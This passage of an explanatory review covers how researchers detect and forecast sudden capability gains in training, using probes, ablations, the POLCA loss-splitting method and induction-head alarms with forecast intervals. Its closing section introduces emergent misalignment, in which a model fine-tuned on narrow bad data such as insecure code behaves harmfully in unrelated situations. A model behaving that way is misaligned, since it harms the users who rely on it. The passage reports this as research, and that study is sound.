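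The sudden drop in loss also appeared in both comparisons, though not on every task. When the researchers chose the best model for each budget from a total of 18,544 training runs, six of the ten tasks had a clear transition. Some of the remaining graph tasks had one when model size was fixed and only the amount of data varied. Other intermediate results, which Naidu and colleagues called loud features, became detectable only during or after the drop, such as the start times in a scheduling task.

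### Removing a quiet feature

A probe can detect information that the network does not use, so Naidu and colleagues removed some of the features and measured the effect. They changed x as little as possible while making the probe's output exactly 0, so that the probe could no longer tell whether the carry was 0 or 1:

new x = x − ((w · x + b) ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

For example, if w is (3, 4), b is 0 and x is (2, 1), the probe's output is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The new x is (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), which gives an output of 0.

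The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction.

| Length of the numbers | Remove the carry | Remove the next digit of the first number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |

Removing the carry substantially impaired performance at every length. Results for the next digit were erratic, perhaps because some networks keep a copy of it in another layer or direction that the probe missed. Removing the list of points still to be visited lowered accuracy by 43.6 points in a graph search, and removing the carry lowered it by 20.3 points in multiplication.

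These ablations were done on fully trained networks, so they don't show that learning the carry early caused the loss to drop later. Testing that would require preventing the feature from forming during training, as Chen and colleagues did with attention to grammatical neighbours. The plots of single runs also include no networks that failed to learn the task, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

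### What a probe can and cannot show

Even an accurate probe leaves open whether the network has computed the feature. When the model is about to write the next answer digit, it has already seen the previous one. The carry from that previous column is 1 exactly when

digit of the first number + digit of the second number − digit of the answer ≥ 1

In the twos column above, this is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the carry is 1. In the units column it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the carry is 0. A linear probe can do this sum itself, so if attention has only brought the two input digits to the right place, the probe can recover the carry perfectly even though the network has not computed it. Gathering the digits is progress, but an earlier stage of it than the probe's success suggests.

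A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on two hidden numbers. Once an untrained network had about 100 hidden neurons, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. To distinguish trained from untrained networks, they reversed the prediction and used the two numbers to predict the network's activity. The numbers explained about 20 per cent of the activity in large untrained networks and 99 per cent in networks trained with strong weight decay. Naidu and colleagues compared their probes with an untrained network of the same size, which guards against the simplest version of mistaking a probe's success for evidence of learning.

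In a language model, probe accuracy can also reach its maximum too early to be useful. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on a model with about a billion weights to separate morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000, average accuracy across the model's layers was about 95 per cent, and it hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps. The paired sentences differed in a single word, so a probe could succeed as soon as the model represented that word distinctly. When the moral meaning depended on a combination of milder words, Reblitz-Richardson reports that probes began to detect it at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the simpler pairs.

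Reblitz-Richardson proposed adding random noise to the model's activations and measuring how much it takes to make the probe fail. This amount kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, but much of the change came from the activations growing larger overall, which makes a fixed amount of noise matter less. The later trend was much flatter once corrected for activation size.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The network may represent the feature in a way that a weighted sum cannot detect, or it may solve the task without the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm uses.

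### Finding breakthroughs without a known circuit

All these measures require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Kangaslahti and colleagues avoid this with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), the method that revealed carrying in their model of three-digit addition by splitting up changes in loss.

To a first approximation, the weights' movement along a direction b between two checkpoints changes the loss on a prediction by

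(slope of the loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slope of the loss for one prediction is −3 along the first and +2 along the second. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2, so the loss falls by only 0.1, and the two larger changes can't be seen from the total. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, then sums the contributions over training to give each prediction a separate curve for every direction. An algorithm groups predictions with similar curves, and the researchers examine each group for what its members have in common.

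They used the directions in which the overall loss curved most sharply, adding a new one every 200 steps. The table compares this choice with alternatives. The middle column gives the largest share of carries in any group. The right-hand column gives the share of groups whose sharpest bend came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

| What the groups are made from | Purest group of carries | Groups with a late bend |
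|---|---|---|
| Loss on each prediction, not split | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Loss split by POLCA's directions | 97% | 35.5% |

Roughly half of the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the unsplit loss did no better than a grouping that ignored carrying. Random directions isolated carries surprisingly well but revealed few late changes. Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, however small, so the 35.5 per cent figure doesn't mean that a third of the groups had dramatic jumps.

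Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a three-layer language model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They found groups of predictions that shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, loss changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. In one case, movement along a direction improved predictions for noun phrases that rename the preceding noun but worsened them for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The researchers labelled the groups partly by hand and did not test whether the directions correspond to circuits.

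POLCA and probes suit different kinds of hidden learning. POLCA can separate improvements that averaging hides or opposing changes cancel out. But its curves measure effects on the loss, so it would miss a carry that the network already represents but cannot yet use. A probe could detect that carry, but only if researchers chose to test for it.

POLCA also takes a lot of computation, since it needs closely spaced checkpoints and repeated calculations of the loss's curvature, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models. It doesn't require a known circuit, but it still analyses a training run after the fact. They chose the directions using checkpoints from the whole run, and discarded any direction along which the average loss had not fallen by the end.

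## Forecasting the arrival of induction heads run by run

Someone forecasting an ability can use only the part of the training run that has already happened. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests a circuit signal under this constraint. Before training the networks for the main tests, Howe fixed the alarm, the forecast and the results that would count as failure, and recorded them in a public code repository. The repository's history shows that these plans came before the results, though registering them with an outside body would have been stronger evidence.

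The study covers 466 grokking runs and 118 runs of small language models. The grokking runs mostly showed how forecasts go wrong, and those lessons influenced the rules for scoring the language-model runs.

### Grokking runs built to fail

Many of the grokking runs come from two companion papers on what controls the delay before generalisation. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 50,000 epochs. All ten ordinary runs generalised, after a median of 19,950 epochs. In other runs, Howe divided the training examples into groups and added a loss term that encouraged the network to represent examples in the same group similarly. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) also tried grouping the examples by the size of the two numbers.

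| Examples grouped by | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| Sum, a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Size of a and of b, in bands of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Random choice | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by difference needs the same waves as addition, so the network can still build the general circuit. It can't build bands of ten from those waves, and it can fit random groups only by memorising them. None of 15 more runs generalised when Howe left out the extra term but made the weight norm follow the inflated path it had taken in the runs grouped by sum.

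Most studies of early signals of grokking have only a few failed runs. This design produces dozens, each with a known cause. Some failures are hard to tell apart from successes. A few runs grouped by sum stalled but kept making internal progress. In one of them, the eight strongest frequencies held 54 per cent of the embedding's strength at epoch 50,000, and test accuracy had risen slowly to 28 per cent.

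Runs like that make it difficult to choose a threshold. In the first companion paper, all 51 runs that generalised had first crossed a low threshold on at least one of two internal measures. One measure was the share of strength in the top eight frequencies, and its threshold was 45 per cent. The stalled run crossed that threshold too. No run reached 80 per cent without generalising, but test accuracy jumped at about the time the measures finished rising, so a threshold that high would give little warning.

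### Why the grokking forecasts broke down

Within one training regime, Howe could use thresholds to forecast when a network would grok, but these thresholds did not transfer to grokking in a different domain.

The companion papers show that changing the settings can greatly shift the timing. When Howe held the weight norm at 45 and kept the grouping by sum, the networks generalised a median of 8.6 times sooner than ordinary runs with the same seeds, and the fastest needed 850 epochs. Without the grouping, each increase of 10 in the norm made generalisation about 31 times slower, which Howe considers an underestimate because the slowest runs never finished. An alarm tuned to give a few thousand epochs of warning in an ordinary run would be useless for a network that generalises in 850.

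False alarms were the more serious problem. Howe wanted an alarm that went off in no more than 5 per cent of the runs that never generalised, but no forecaster achieved this on the algorithmic tasks. Some blocked runs gave a stronger signal than runs that later grokked. If one run's score peaks at 0.6 before it groks and a blocked run's score reaches 0.7, any threshold low enough to catch the first will also set off the alarm in the second.

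Another signal, from a probe that needed no labels, failed a confirmation test. It had been responding to Howe's intervention instead of the approach of generalisation. This mistake is easy to make because intervening on a network's internal representations can change a measure of those representations whether or not the network is about to generalise.

Howe also found that a false-alarm limit means little with very few failed runs. With only one failed run, setting the threshold just above its highest score gives a false-alarm rate of zero, even if the signal is useless. Howe therefore began to require a minimum number of failed runs.

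### Thirty transformers that differed only in their seed

For the language-model half, Howe chose induction, because researchers already knew its precursor, the previous-token head. The alarm tracks the previous-token score:

previous-token score = average attention from each token to the token just before it

Olsson and colleagues calculate it on ordinary training text and average it over ten examples. The prefix-matching score instead measures the induction head itself, on repeated random tokens.

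Howe's alarm goes off when the previous-token score reaches 0.10. On a 128-token sequence, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it would score about 0.035. The threshold is therefore well above the score of an unspecialised head at that length, but far below that of a fully formed previous-token head, which can come close to 1.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed between runs. The formula based on batch size and context size therefore gives the same prediction for every run.

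Howe also trained 15 runs in which induction could not form. Researchers can block an ability by removing whatever in the training data makes it worth learning, or by using an architecture that can't support it. Earlier results suggest that both should work, since neither the ordinary one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues nor the shortest-context models of Aoyama and colleagues formed induction heads.

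| | Previous-token alarm | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with arrival | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median lead time | 975 steps | 50 steps |

The previous-token alarm did not fire in any of the 15 blocked runs. In the other 30, the order in which it fired almost exactly matched the order in which induction arrived. For comparison, the rank correlation between neuron synchronisation and grokking was only 0.18. The alarm fired a median of 975 steps before induction arrived, a lead of about 15 per cent of the time induction took to arrive.

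The loss threshold gives a lead of only 50 steps, so it is closer to detecting induction than forecasting it. Howe had planned to judge alarms by rank correlation alone, but gave that up after seeing that an alarm with almost no lead scored well. Howe now recommends always reporting rank correlation and lead together.

Some networks took much longer than others to learn induction, and the high correlation shows that most of that difference arose before the alarm went off. Once the previous-token head had begun to form, the rest of the process took a similar number of training steps in every run. This is why the precursor predicts induction so well, but the same pattern may not hold for other abilities. If the slowest and most variable stage came after the precursor, the same kind of alarm would give a much poorer forecast.

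### From an alarm to a forecast interval

A forecast interval gives a range for when an ability will arrive after an alarm. Howe used conformal prediction, which builds this interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. In a simple version, one records the gap between alarm and arrival in 15 calibration runs. If a new run is no different in kind, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 16 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of the original 15 gaps is 14 in 16, or 87.5 per cent. The method works without a theory of why the gaps vary, provided the new run is like the old ones.

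Howe's interval was 300 steps wide, and induction arrived within it in all 15 runs left out of the calibration. Arrival times were spread over 1,750 steps, so a fixed interval chosen without looking at the network's internals would have to be about six times as wide as the one based on the alarm to cover them all.

Howe had also set a minimum for the spread in arrival times across seeds, since there would be nothing to forecast if induction heads arrived at the same time in every run. The actual spread was only slightly above that minimum.

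The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but so few blocked runs cannot give a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 18 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms in 15 runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm.

### Blind tests on new settings

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on two configurations that had not been used to set it. Each time, Howe published the rule before training the runs. A third blind test, run later, used a revised rule.

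| Test | What was new | Arrivals inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Seed | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Configuration | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | Configuration | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test, revised rule | Learning rate | 5 of 5 |

Few studies of progress measures have passed a test of this kind. For example, Wang and colleagues' alarm for grokking missed every network that grokked in a new group of seeds on the same task. However, each blind test changed only one or two settings, and Howe later found that the first two tests were easier than they looked, because neither configuration changed how long induction took to arrive.

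Howe also learned to define the event by a fixed standard. An earlier definition dated an ability's arrival to the point where its score reached half its eventual maximum. A single unusually high score late in training could move that date, and nobody can know the maximum until the run ends.

### A language that sets off false alarms

In the first set of blocked runs, the networks may have had no reason to form a previous-token head, so avoiding a false alarm was an easy test. Howe therefore looked for a language in which the head would form for some other reason.

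In the original language, the next token depends on the current one, so information about the token before it is useful mainly for induction. In the new language, the next token depends on the last two. As a made-up example, "7" might follow "red square" while "2" follows "blue square". To predict what follows "square", a network must use the token before "square", so it needs a previous-token head even if it never learns induction.

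Howe trained ten runs on such a language with induction blocked, and the simple alarm went off in all ten, a failure Howe had predicted before running the test. The language took several attempts to design, because it had to give the network enough to learn for the head to form, but not so much that induction didn't arrive within the training time in the runs where it was possible.

English is probably closer to this second language. After "York", for instance, the best guess for the next word depends a lot on whether "New" came before it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that attention to the previous token is useful in itself for predicting text. The simple alarm's clean record on the original language may therefore be a poor guide to its false-alarm rate in a real language model.

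An experiment in *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) supports this. Dong trained models with 70 million weights on plain text and included passages of repeated tokens, which make induction worth learning, either from the start or later in training. Induction appeared after about 500 steps when the passages were there from the start, but when they were added after 3,600 steps, it did not appear in the next 4,400. The previous-token head kept growing before the passages were added, so its score did not show that induction was becoming harder to learn. Neither did the validation loss, which fell smoothly.

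Dong traced the problem to the other attention heads, which had settled into fixed patterns while they learned from the plain text. Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend made induction possible again in all six runs. Resetting the weights that determine what the heads copy made no difference. A forecaster would therefore need to know whether the first part of the circuit exists and whether the network still has heads free to complete it.

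### Adding behaviour to the alarm

Howe fixed the alarm by adding a second condition. The combined alarm goes off only if the previous-token score is high enough and a graded test of behaviour shows some improvement at the same evaluation. A graded test, such as the average rank of the right token, registers partial progress.

The combined alarm raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs covering both kinds of language. In the new language, where induction was possible, the order of the alarms matched the order of arrival (rank correlation of 1).

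The repair weakens the original claim. Circuit-based measures are attractive because they might reveal learning before behaviour changes, but the combined alarm cannot go off until behaviour has started to change. It signals that an ability that has just begun to show will soon reach a fixed standard. It also can't go off any earlier than the simple alarm with the same threshold, so the added reliability may come with less lead time.

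The circuit signal is still needed, because Howe found that each signal alone gave false alarms in some setting. A small improvement in behaviour or a rising previous-token score can have many causes, but the two together point more specifically to induction. The combined alarm is also a progress measure in a weaker sense, since it goes off before an ordinary accuracy score changes abruptly.

A developer monitoring a model therefore needs a sensitive test of the ability as well as knowledge of its precursor. With such a test, the developer could get part of the warning from behaviour alone, so the fairest comparison for a circuit signal is with the best graded test available rather than with accuracy.

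### Why a fixed offset fails

Howe's first rule added a fixed number of steps to the time of the alarm:

forecast arrival = alarm + 975

To find out what sets this gap, Howe changed the learning rate and the batch size separately. Halving the batch size made the gap 2.35 times as long in steps, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Neither setting alone determined the gap, contrary to what Howe had expected. If the gap had depended only on how many examples the network had processed, halving the batch size would have doubled it in steps and halving the learning rate would have left it unchanged.

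Halving the learning rate therefore makes the fixed rule badly wrong. The typical gap grows from 975 steps to about 2,210, so the forecast is more than 1,200 steps too early, which is four times the width of the 300-step interval.

Looking back over 80 runs from both languages and all the settings, Howe noticed that the alarm came at nearly the same fraction of the way to the event. The median was 0.843, half of the runs were between 0.825 and 0.865, and the full range was 0.739 to 0.898. Arrival times in these runs differed by a factor of three. Dividing by 0.843 is the same as multiplying by 1.19, which gives the revised rule:

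forecast arrival = 1.19 × alarm time

The interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, which corresponds to the full range of fractions in the 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, the calculation is

- forecast: 1.19 × 5,500 = 6,545
- earliest: 1.11 × 5,500 = 6,105
- latest: 1.36 × 5,500 = 7,480

The table compares the two rules on typical runs. The times are illustrations worked out from the median gap and the median fraction.

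| | Usual learning rate | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5,240 | 11,900 |
| Arrival | 6,210 | 14,100 |
| Forecast with the fixed offset | 6,215 | 12,875 |
| Forecast with the ratio | 6,240 | 14,160 |

Howe had found the ratio in existing data, so it needed a new test. Howe froze the interval and trained networks at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five arrivals fell inside the interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm time, and new blocked runs produced no false alarms.

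The ratio rule is more flexible, but its interval is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval spans 1,375 steps, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps required for a constant guess in the original 30 runs. The rule is most useful when the settings have changed and nobody knows the usual arrival time. The five new runs were so consistent that a narrower interval would have covered them too, but five runs are too few to justify one.

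### Another ratio, from public models

Dong found a similar rule using the public checkpoints of the Pythia models. Dong recorded when the best previous-token score and the best prefix-matching score each reached 0.5. In five models, the prefix-matching score took 1.241 times as long to get there. Dong then used this same ratio to predict the timing in six other models. The median error was 5 per cent, and every prediction was within 25 per cent. OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244.

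To check whether the previous-token head's timing was informative, Dong repeated the exercise with 200 randomly chosen heads. Predictions based on their timing were off by 42.5 per cent, no better than guessing, compared with 8.7 per cent for the previous-token head.

The figures 1.24 and 1.19 are close partly by coincidence, because Dong's threshold for the precursor is five times Howe's. The test was also easier than it might seem, because five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on the same text with duplicates removed. Where Dong had already measured the ordinary version of the same size, that version's arrival time would probably have been a good forecast too. The median error rose as high as 13 per cent with other thresholds and other ways of estimating times between checkpoints.

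Nobody has a settled explanation for a constant ratio. In Dong's theory, the missing parts of a circuit must all form together by chance, and each additional part multiplies the average wait by the same factor. This predicts a ratio between average times, but waits that depend purely on chance vary widely. If such a gap averaged 1,000 steps, it would be under 200 in nearly one run in five and over 2,000 in about one in seven, whereas Howe's gaps were far more regular. Dong did observe regular waits in easier tasks, where chance mattered less, and induction may be one of them. Howe tentatively suggests that induction competes with other learnable patterns for the network's updates, so anything that slows the competition lengthens both stages.

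### Reading public checkpoints

Howe's controlled tests cover one ability, whose precursor researchers already knew, in two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages. To see whether the same order holds in ordinary language models, Howe measured seven public sets of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. The largest of these models had about a billion weights. The previous-token head formed first in all three families. In OLMo-2, it had already formed after 1 billion training tokens, when the model still couldn't do induction.

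In Pythia, the precursor appeared earlier than Howe had predicted, and the loss was a stronger signal than expected. The version with 70 million weights also lost some of its induction ability late in training, so correctly forecasting when an ability will arrive does not guarantee that the finished model will keep it.

The checkpoints for Pythia and OLMo are too far apart to measure lead times precisely. Pythia's come at doubling intervals up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*). If the alarm came at step 400 and induction at step 476, both would first appear in the checkpoint at step 512 and seem simultaneous. When induction comes at 1.19 times the alarm step, as in this example, the gap exceeds 1,000 steps only for alarms after about step 5,300, and induction heads form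 much earlier than that in Pythia. For OLMo, Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first regular checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably formed already.

A more basic limitation is that Howe had one run for each configuration, which is enough to show that the precursor came first but not that it predicts differences between runs. Models of different sizes or families may learn both the precursor and induction at different times because of their settings, which are known in advance. Dong's test has the same weakness because the models differed in size or training data, not only in seed.

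*PolyPythias* (2025) describes public training runs that differ only in their seed, with nine additional runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. So far, their results don't clearly support forecasts based on the previous-token head. Trott tracked the head in nine seeds at each of four sizes and found that its attention began to rise between about steps 512 and 2,000. The curve was nearly the same in every seed of a given size.

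Baherwani and colleagues, in contrast, found that models trained from different seeds learned to complete a repeated sequence at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned to. The researchers also took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, but only when they transferred patterns from many heads at once, including previous-token heads and heads that copy.

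If the precursor forms at the same time in every seed while the ability arrives at very different times, the precursor's timing cannot show which model will acquire the ability first. But the two findings may not conflict with Howe's. Baherwani and colleagues' task was to continue a particular sequence correctly, which may need more than a working induction head. Trott used widely spaced checkpoints, which could hide small differences between seeds. In Howe's 30 runs, arrival times were spread over a little more than a quarter of the typical time to arrival, which would be only about 140 steps in a model that learns induction at around step 500.

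Measuring differences that small would require new training runs with more frequent checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows that this is practical for a small model. It includes a new run of the 14-million-weight Pythia model, made specifically to watch induction heads form, with a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Repeating that run with a few dozen seeds, and saving checkpoints even more often around the transition, would directly test Howe's rule on natural text.

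## Forecasting capabilities in larger models

When Howe forecast induction, researchers already knew which kind of attention head forms first, and that kind formed in every run. The head's score took little compute to calculate at each checkpoint, and Howe had dozens of similar runs for setting the threshold and the interval. A developer would need all of this to forecast another ability in a large model by the same method.

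### Knowing the mechanism first

Researchers have no finished circuit to study for abilities that no model has yet, and a warning would matter most for those abilities.

Even when a suitable model exists, explaining how it works is hard. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how a model's components produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

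One reliable component may be enough for a progress measure, even without a complete account of the model. The previous-token head is only a small part of a language model, but its function is simple enough to check by looking at where it attends. An ability such as finding security flaws in software probably depends on many mechanisms, and it isn't obvious which would form early enough to give a warning or which would form last.

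Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, though Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata attributes earlier difficulties to flawed architectures and weak tools. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one well-known image model made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent of them do in models with ordinary architectural improvements. If the hypothesis is right, finding a component to track may become much easier, but researchers would still have to go back through the checkpoints to learn which components form early.

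### Whether a larger model uses the same mechanism

A measure developed on small models is useful for a large one only if both use the same mechanism. Induction heads are the best example of a shared mechanism, since Olsson and colleagues found them in models with up to 13 billion weights. Even with induction heads, tracking a single head may not be enough, because the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied in Pythia depended on the attention patterns of many heads at once.

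A circuit may also change its layout as it develops. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research on models that learn new facts in further training. The model first builds a rough circuit whose connections change quickly, then later settles on a layout and refines it. A measure tied to a fixed list of components would be least reliable in the first phase, when an early warning would have to come.

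One way round this is to measure how consistent a model's circuits are, whatever their components. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* tests this on Llama-3.2-1B, a public model with about a billion weights. A model's circuits are stable if it handles the different parts of a task in the same way. For instance, a model that adds two-digit and three-digit numbers with unrelated circuits would have low stability. On tasks that include factual retrieval and logical reasoning, the researchers found evidence that stability rises when a model stops relying on memorisation and falls when it forgets a skill.

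This measure works for any task or architecture, and researchers can compute it on the training data. However, the hypothesis is that stability changes at the same time as the model's performance. If so, the measure would be a good way to detect a transition, but it would need to change earlier to forecast one.

### The cost of a reading

Low computation is the easiest condition for simple measures to meet. A developer can compute an attention score by running a few short passages through the checkpoint, which takes very little computation compared with training. Methods that require new training runs, such as clamping, are impractical for a large model.

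A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training one takes a lot of compute, but reading a feature afterwards takes little. However, the dictionary is fitted to the checkpoint it was trained on and may not fit others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that a short period of extra training leaves a model's activations similar enough to use the same dictionary before and after, but that longer training may require other tools. A dictionary would probably fit even worse over a full training run, which starts from random weights.

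### One large run and few like it

Calibration is harder. If a conformal interval spans all the gaps between alarm and arrival in n earlier runs, the chance that it covers a new run of the same kind is

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

The guaranteed probability is 87.5 per cent with 15 earlier runs, 67 per cent with five and 33 per cent with two. Reaching 95 per cent takes 39 runs, and a developer is unlikely to train a flagship model that many times. Training smaller models that often is affordable, but the guarantee doesn't cover a run that differs in kind from the calibration runs.

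The number of runs matters partly because different runs can learn the same ability at different points. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Pythia models of the same size varied widely in when they learned to repeat a sequence and to identify indirect objects, which means completing a sentence such as "Ann met Tom, and Ann gave a book to" with the other person's name. Larger models learned such tasks earlier on average and failed less often.

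Chance can therefore make an ability seem to depend on size. Suppose models learn a task with 20 per cent of random seeds at one size and 80 per cent at the next size up. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the small one fails and the large one succeeds. The result would look like a sharp threshold, even though the success rate rose without one.

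To see where the randomness comes from, Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit was the parity of three out of 16 input bits. Each sudden drop in loss came when the network learned which inputs one of the outputs depended on. Networks trained with different seeds learned the outputs in a different order and at different times. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The search for the right attention pattern seems to cause both the sudden drops and their unpredictable timing.

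Results vary less between seeds on broader tests. According to Barez and colleagues, the *PolyPythias* runs generally acquired abilities at similar stages whatever their seed, though a few runs differed substantially. Baherwani and colleagues based each of their main tests on a single example, while a benchmark averages over many, which may hide some of the variation. An internal signal could be useful to forecasters because it might predict the variation between seeds, which model size and other known settings can't.

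Estimating false alarms also requires runs in which the ability never appears. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project described by Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues made such runs at a moderate scale. They filtered material related to biological hazards out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Any proposed alarm for that knowledge that went off during such a run would be a false alarm.

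### Jumps that come from the score

Some sudden jumps don't require an internal measure. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities seem to emerge abruptly as models get larger because researchers score them with metrics that give no credit for partial success. For example, if a problem has a ten-token answer and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

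| Accuracy per token, p | Whole answer right, p¹⁰ | Loss on the whole answer, −10 ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising accuracy per token from 50 to 70 per cent increases the share of correct answers by less than three percentage points, while raising it from 80 to 99 per cent increases the share by 80 points. The loss falls steadily throughout. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets half of its tokens right has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

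Where this explanation applies, a finer-grained score of the model's output can provide the warning without any knowledge of the circuit. The explanation probably accounts for much of the delay between the rise in induction-head scores and the rise in copying accuracy.

The choice of score does not explain the plateaus in grokking, factual recall, sparse parity or binary addition, where the loss itself stays flat or gets worse. It also does not explain the jumps in BERT's grammar, which remained under continuous scores. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence, but note that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during single training runs.

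It is less clear how far the argument applies to the jumps in Pythia. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the right token, a continuous measure, and it stayed very low until it rose sharply between two checkpoints. But a plot of probability can also hide progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat, although on a logarithmic scale it covers half the distance to certainty.

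A jump in score caused by the metric can still matter in practice. If a task is useful only when all ten tokens are right, the model becomes useful over a fairly narrow range of per-token accuracy, p. But the developer can predict this by measuring p and extrapolating.

Some evidence also links emergence across model sizes to emergence during training. Kendiukhov cites research in which training loss predicted a model's abilities better than its number of weights did. An ability that seems to require a certain size may instead require a loss that only large models reach, partway through training. If so, saved checkpoints of a large model would include the intermediate stages that researchers miss when they compare only finished models.

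### Predicting learning curves from task vectors

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the closest evidence for models with billions of weights. It followed 91 simple tasks in public checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires a model to produce the "-ing" form and write it in capitals.

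The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model reached 80 per cent accuracy. By this measure, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.81, even though some of the models had trained on quite different data. Models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, and before both parts in only three. The order was much less consistent when the threshold was a fixed fraction of each model's own best score, and the average correlation fell to about 0.5.

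If models learn skills in a stable order, that order allows a rough forecast without measuring a model's internals. A model that has learned the parts of a task will probably learn to combine them next, but the order doesn't show how long that will take.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model's activations contain information about the learning curves. For each task, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompts the model answered correctly, which gave a list of numbers called a function vector (one kind of task vector). Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. To predict the curve of a combined task, they left it out and calculated

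predicted accuracy at step t = sum of (weight × accuracy at step t) over the other tasks

The weights depend on how similar the vectors are. In a made-up example, two other tasks have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and accuracies of 50 and 20 per cent, so the predicted accuracy is 38 per cent.

On average, the predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation in accuracy over training, depending on the model. These figures are squared correlations, which measure how well the shape of a predicted curve matches the real one but not whether its height is right. When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks to predict the largest model's accuracy, the share explained rose slightly, from 84 to 86 per cent, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. An error of that size could greatly change a forecast of when the model would reach 80 per cent accuracy.

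More importantly, the method does not predict future accuracy, because each prediction uses the accuracy of the other tasks at the same training step. Calculating the vector also requires prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already succeed at the task at least some of the time. The method could still save a developer from testing every task at every checkpoint. It might be able to forecast if it used vectors and curves from an earlier model, which would be worth testing because the order of learning is so stable.

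### Persona features in fine-tuning

Internal signals have also pointed to a safety problem in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The problem, called emergent misalignment, is that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. "Emergent" here means that narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour, not that the misbehaviour appears suddenly during training or as models get larger.

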